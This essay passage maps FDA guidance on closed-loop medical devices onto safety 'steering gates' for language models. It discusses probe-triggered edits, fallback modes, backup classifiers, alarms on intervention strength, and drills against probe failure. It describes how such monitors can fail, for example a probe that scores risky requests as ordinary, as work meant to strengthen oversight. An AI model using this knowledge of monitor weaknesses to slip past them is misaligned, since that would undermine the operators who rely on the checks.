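Medical regulators have thought about failed sensors for longer than AI developers have. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives nonbinding advice on devices such as automatic insulin pumps and ventilators, parts of which may also apply to implanted brain stimulators. It gives no specific advice on machine learning, but many of its recommendations have a fairly direct counterpart in steering:

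| Recommendation for a medical device | Possible counterpart for a steering gate |
|---|---|
| Start automatic control only with enough information about the patient | Turn the gate on only after its probe has passed tests on the current model version |
| Limit the dose, its total over time and how fast it changes | Limit the edit's strength, its duration and the change between tokens |
| Warn when the dose stays at its maximum without reaching the goal | Stop the answer if it remains risky under the strongest edit |
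| Watch for sensor faults and calibration drift | Regularly send the gate prompts known to be risky |
| Record changes of mode and adjustments | Record every trigger, its strength and every switch to a fallback |
| Test control loops together if they will act together | Test gates for refusal and honesty with both running |

The last row describes a real concern for brain stimulators. According to the FDA's approval summary for Medtronic's adaptive system, if a patient has two implanted stimulators, one could respond to the other's pulses. The labelling therefore rules out adaptive stimulation in patients with more than one stimulator.

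The FDA's guidance also warns that automatic control can hide a worsening condition. If a device keeps a patient's blood pressure normal by giving more and more of a drug, the blood-pressure alarm may never sound. A steering loop could similarly hold a probe's score down by applying ever stronger edits to the model. An operator who watched only the score would miss this, so the strength of the intervention needs its own alarm.

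#### Falling back to a fixed setting

A fallback mode is how a device operates when it detects a fault and can't continue normally. In the FDA's example, a drug pump loses contact with its sensor, alerts the user and keeps delivering the drug at a preset level. Marks and colleagues likewise write that a closed-loop stimulator should always have a fallback mode.

Adaptive stimulators generally fall back on constant stimulation. A patient using Medtronic's system can pause the adaptive mode, which returns the device to a fixed level the clinician chose. The device worn by Caffi and colleagues' patient switched to a constant setting automatically. According to the FDA's approval summary, Medtronic also tested the risk that electromagnetic interference would hide the brain signal and showed that it had adequately controlled that risk.

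*DyNeuMo Mk-2* (Toth, Zamora and colleagues, 2020) describes a research implant that follows a daily schedule for its ordinary level of stimulation. A detected event can override the schedule, and the patient can override both by pressing a button that starts a preset fallback programme. The implant changes stimulation strength gradually, because sudden changes can cause tingling and similar sensations, and keeps it within limits that the clinician knows to be safe.

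When the gate is not working, the best fixed edit for a language model can be stronger than the one used in normal operation. The triggered edit then prevents nothing, so the choice is between a fixed edit and no edit. In the opening example, a full-strength fixed edit becomes worthwhile once a failure is 17,000 times as bad as the side effects on one reply, compared with 330,000 times when the gate works. An operator could therefore use a weak fixed edit normally and switch to a stronger one, tested in advance, until the gate is working again.

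A second detector may be better still. The FDA's guidance mentions backup sensors as well as fallback modes, and a cascade like Anthropic's already has a second detector. If its probe failed, the operator could send all traffic to the second classifier instead of the usual 5.5%, raising that classifier's load to about 18 times its normal level. The classifier would also need its own tested threshold, because its score would no longer be combined with the probe's.

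These fallbacks help only after someone or something detects the failure. If a probe gives ordinary-looking scores to risky requests, the floor is the only one of these protections that works until a test exposes the problem.

The switch needs testing too. The FDA recommends testing devices with noisy or missing sensor readings, failed components and the worst conditions they are likely to face, and checking that users can take over when the device requires it. An operator could test a gate by withholding, freezing and randomising its scores in the middle of long conversations, then check the model's answers and measure how long staff take to respond. The FDA also warns that people who supervise automatic systems can become complacent and lose the skills they need to step in, so a single successful drill before launch isn't enough.
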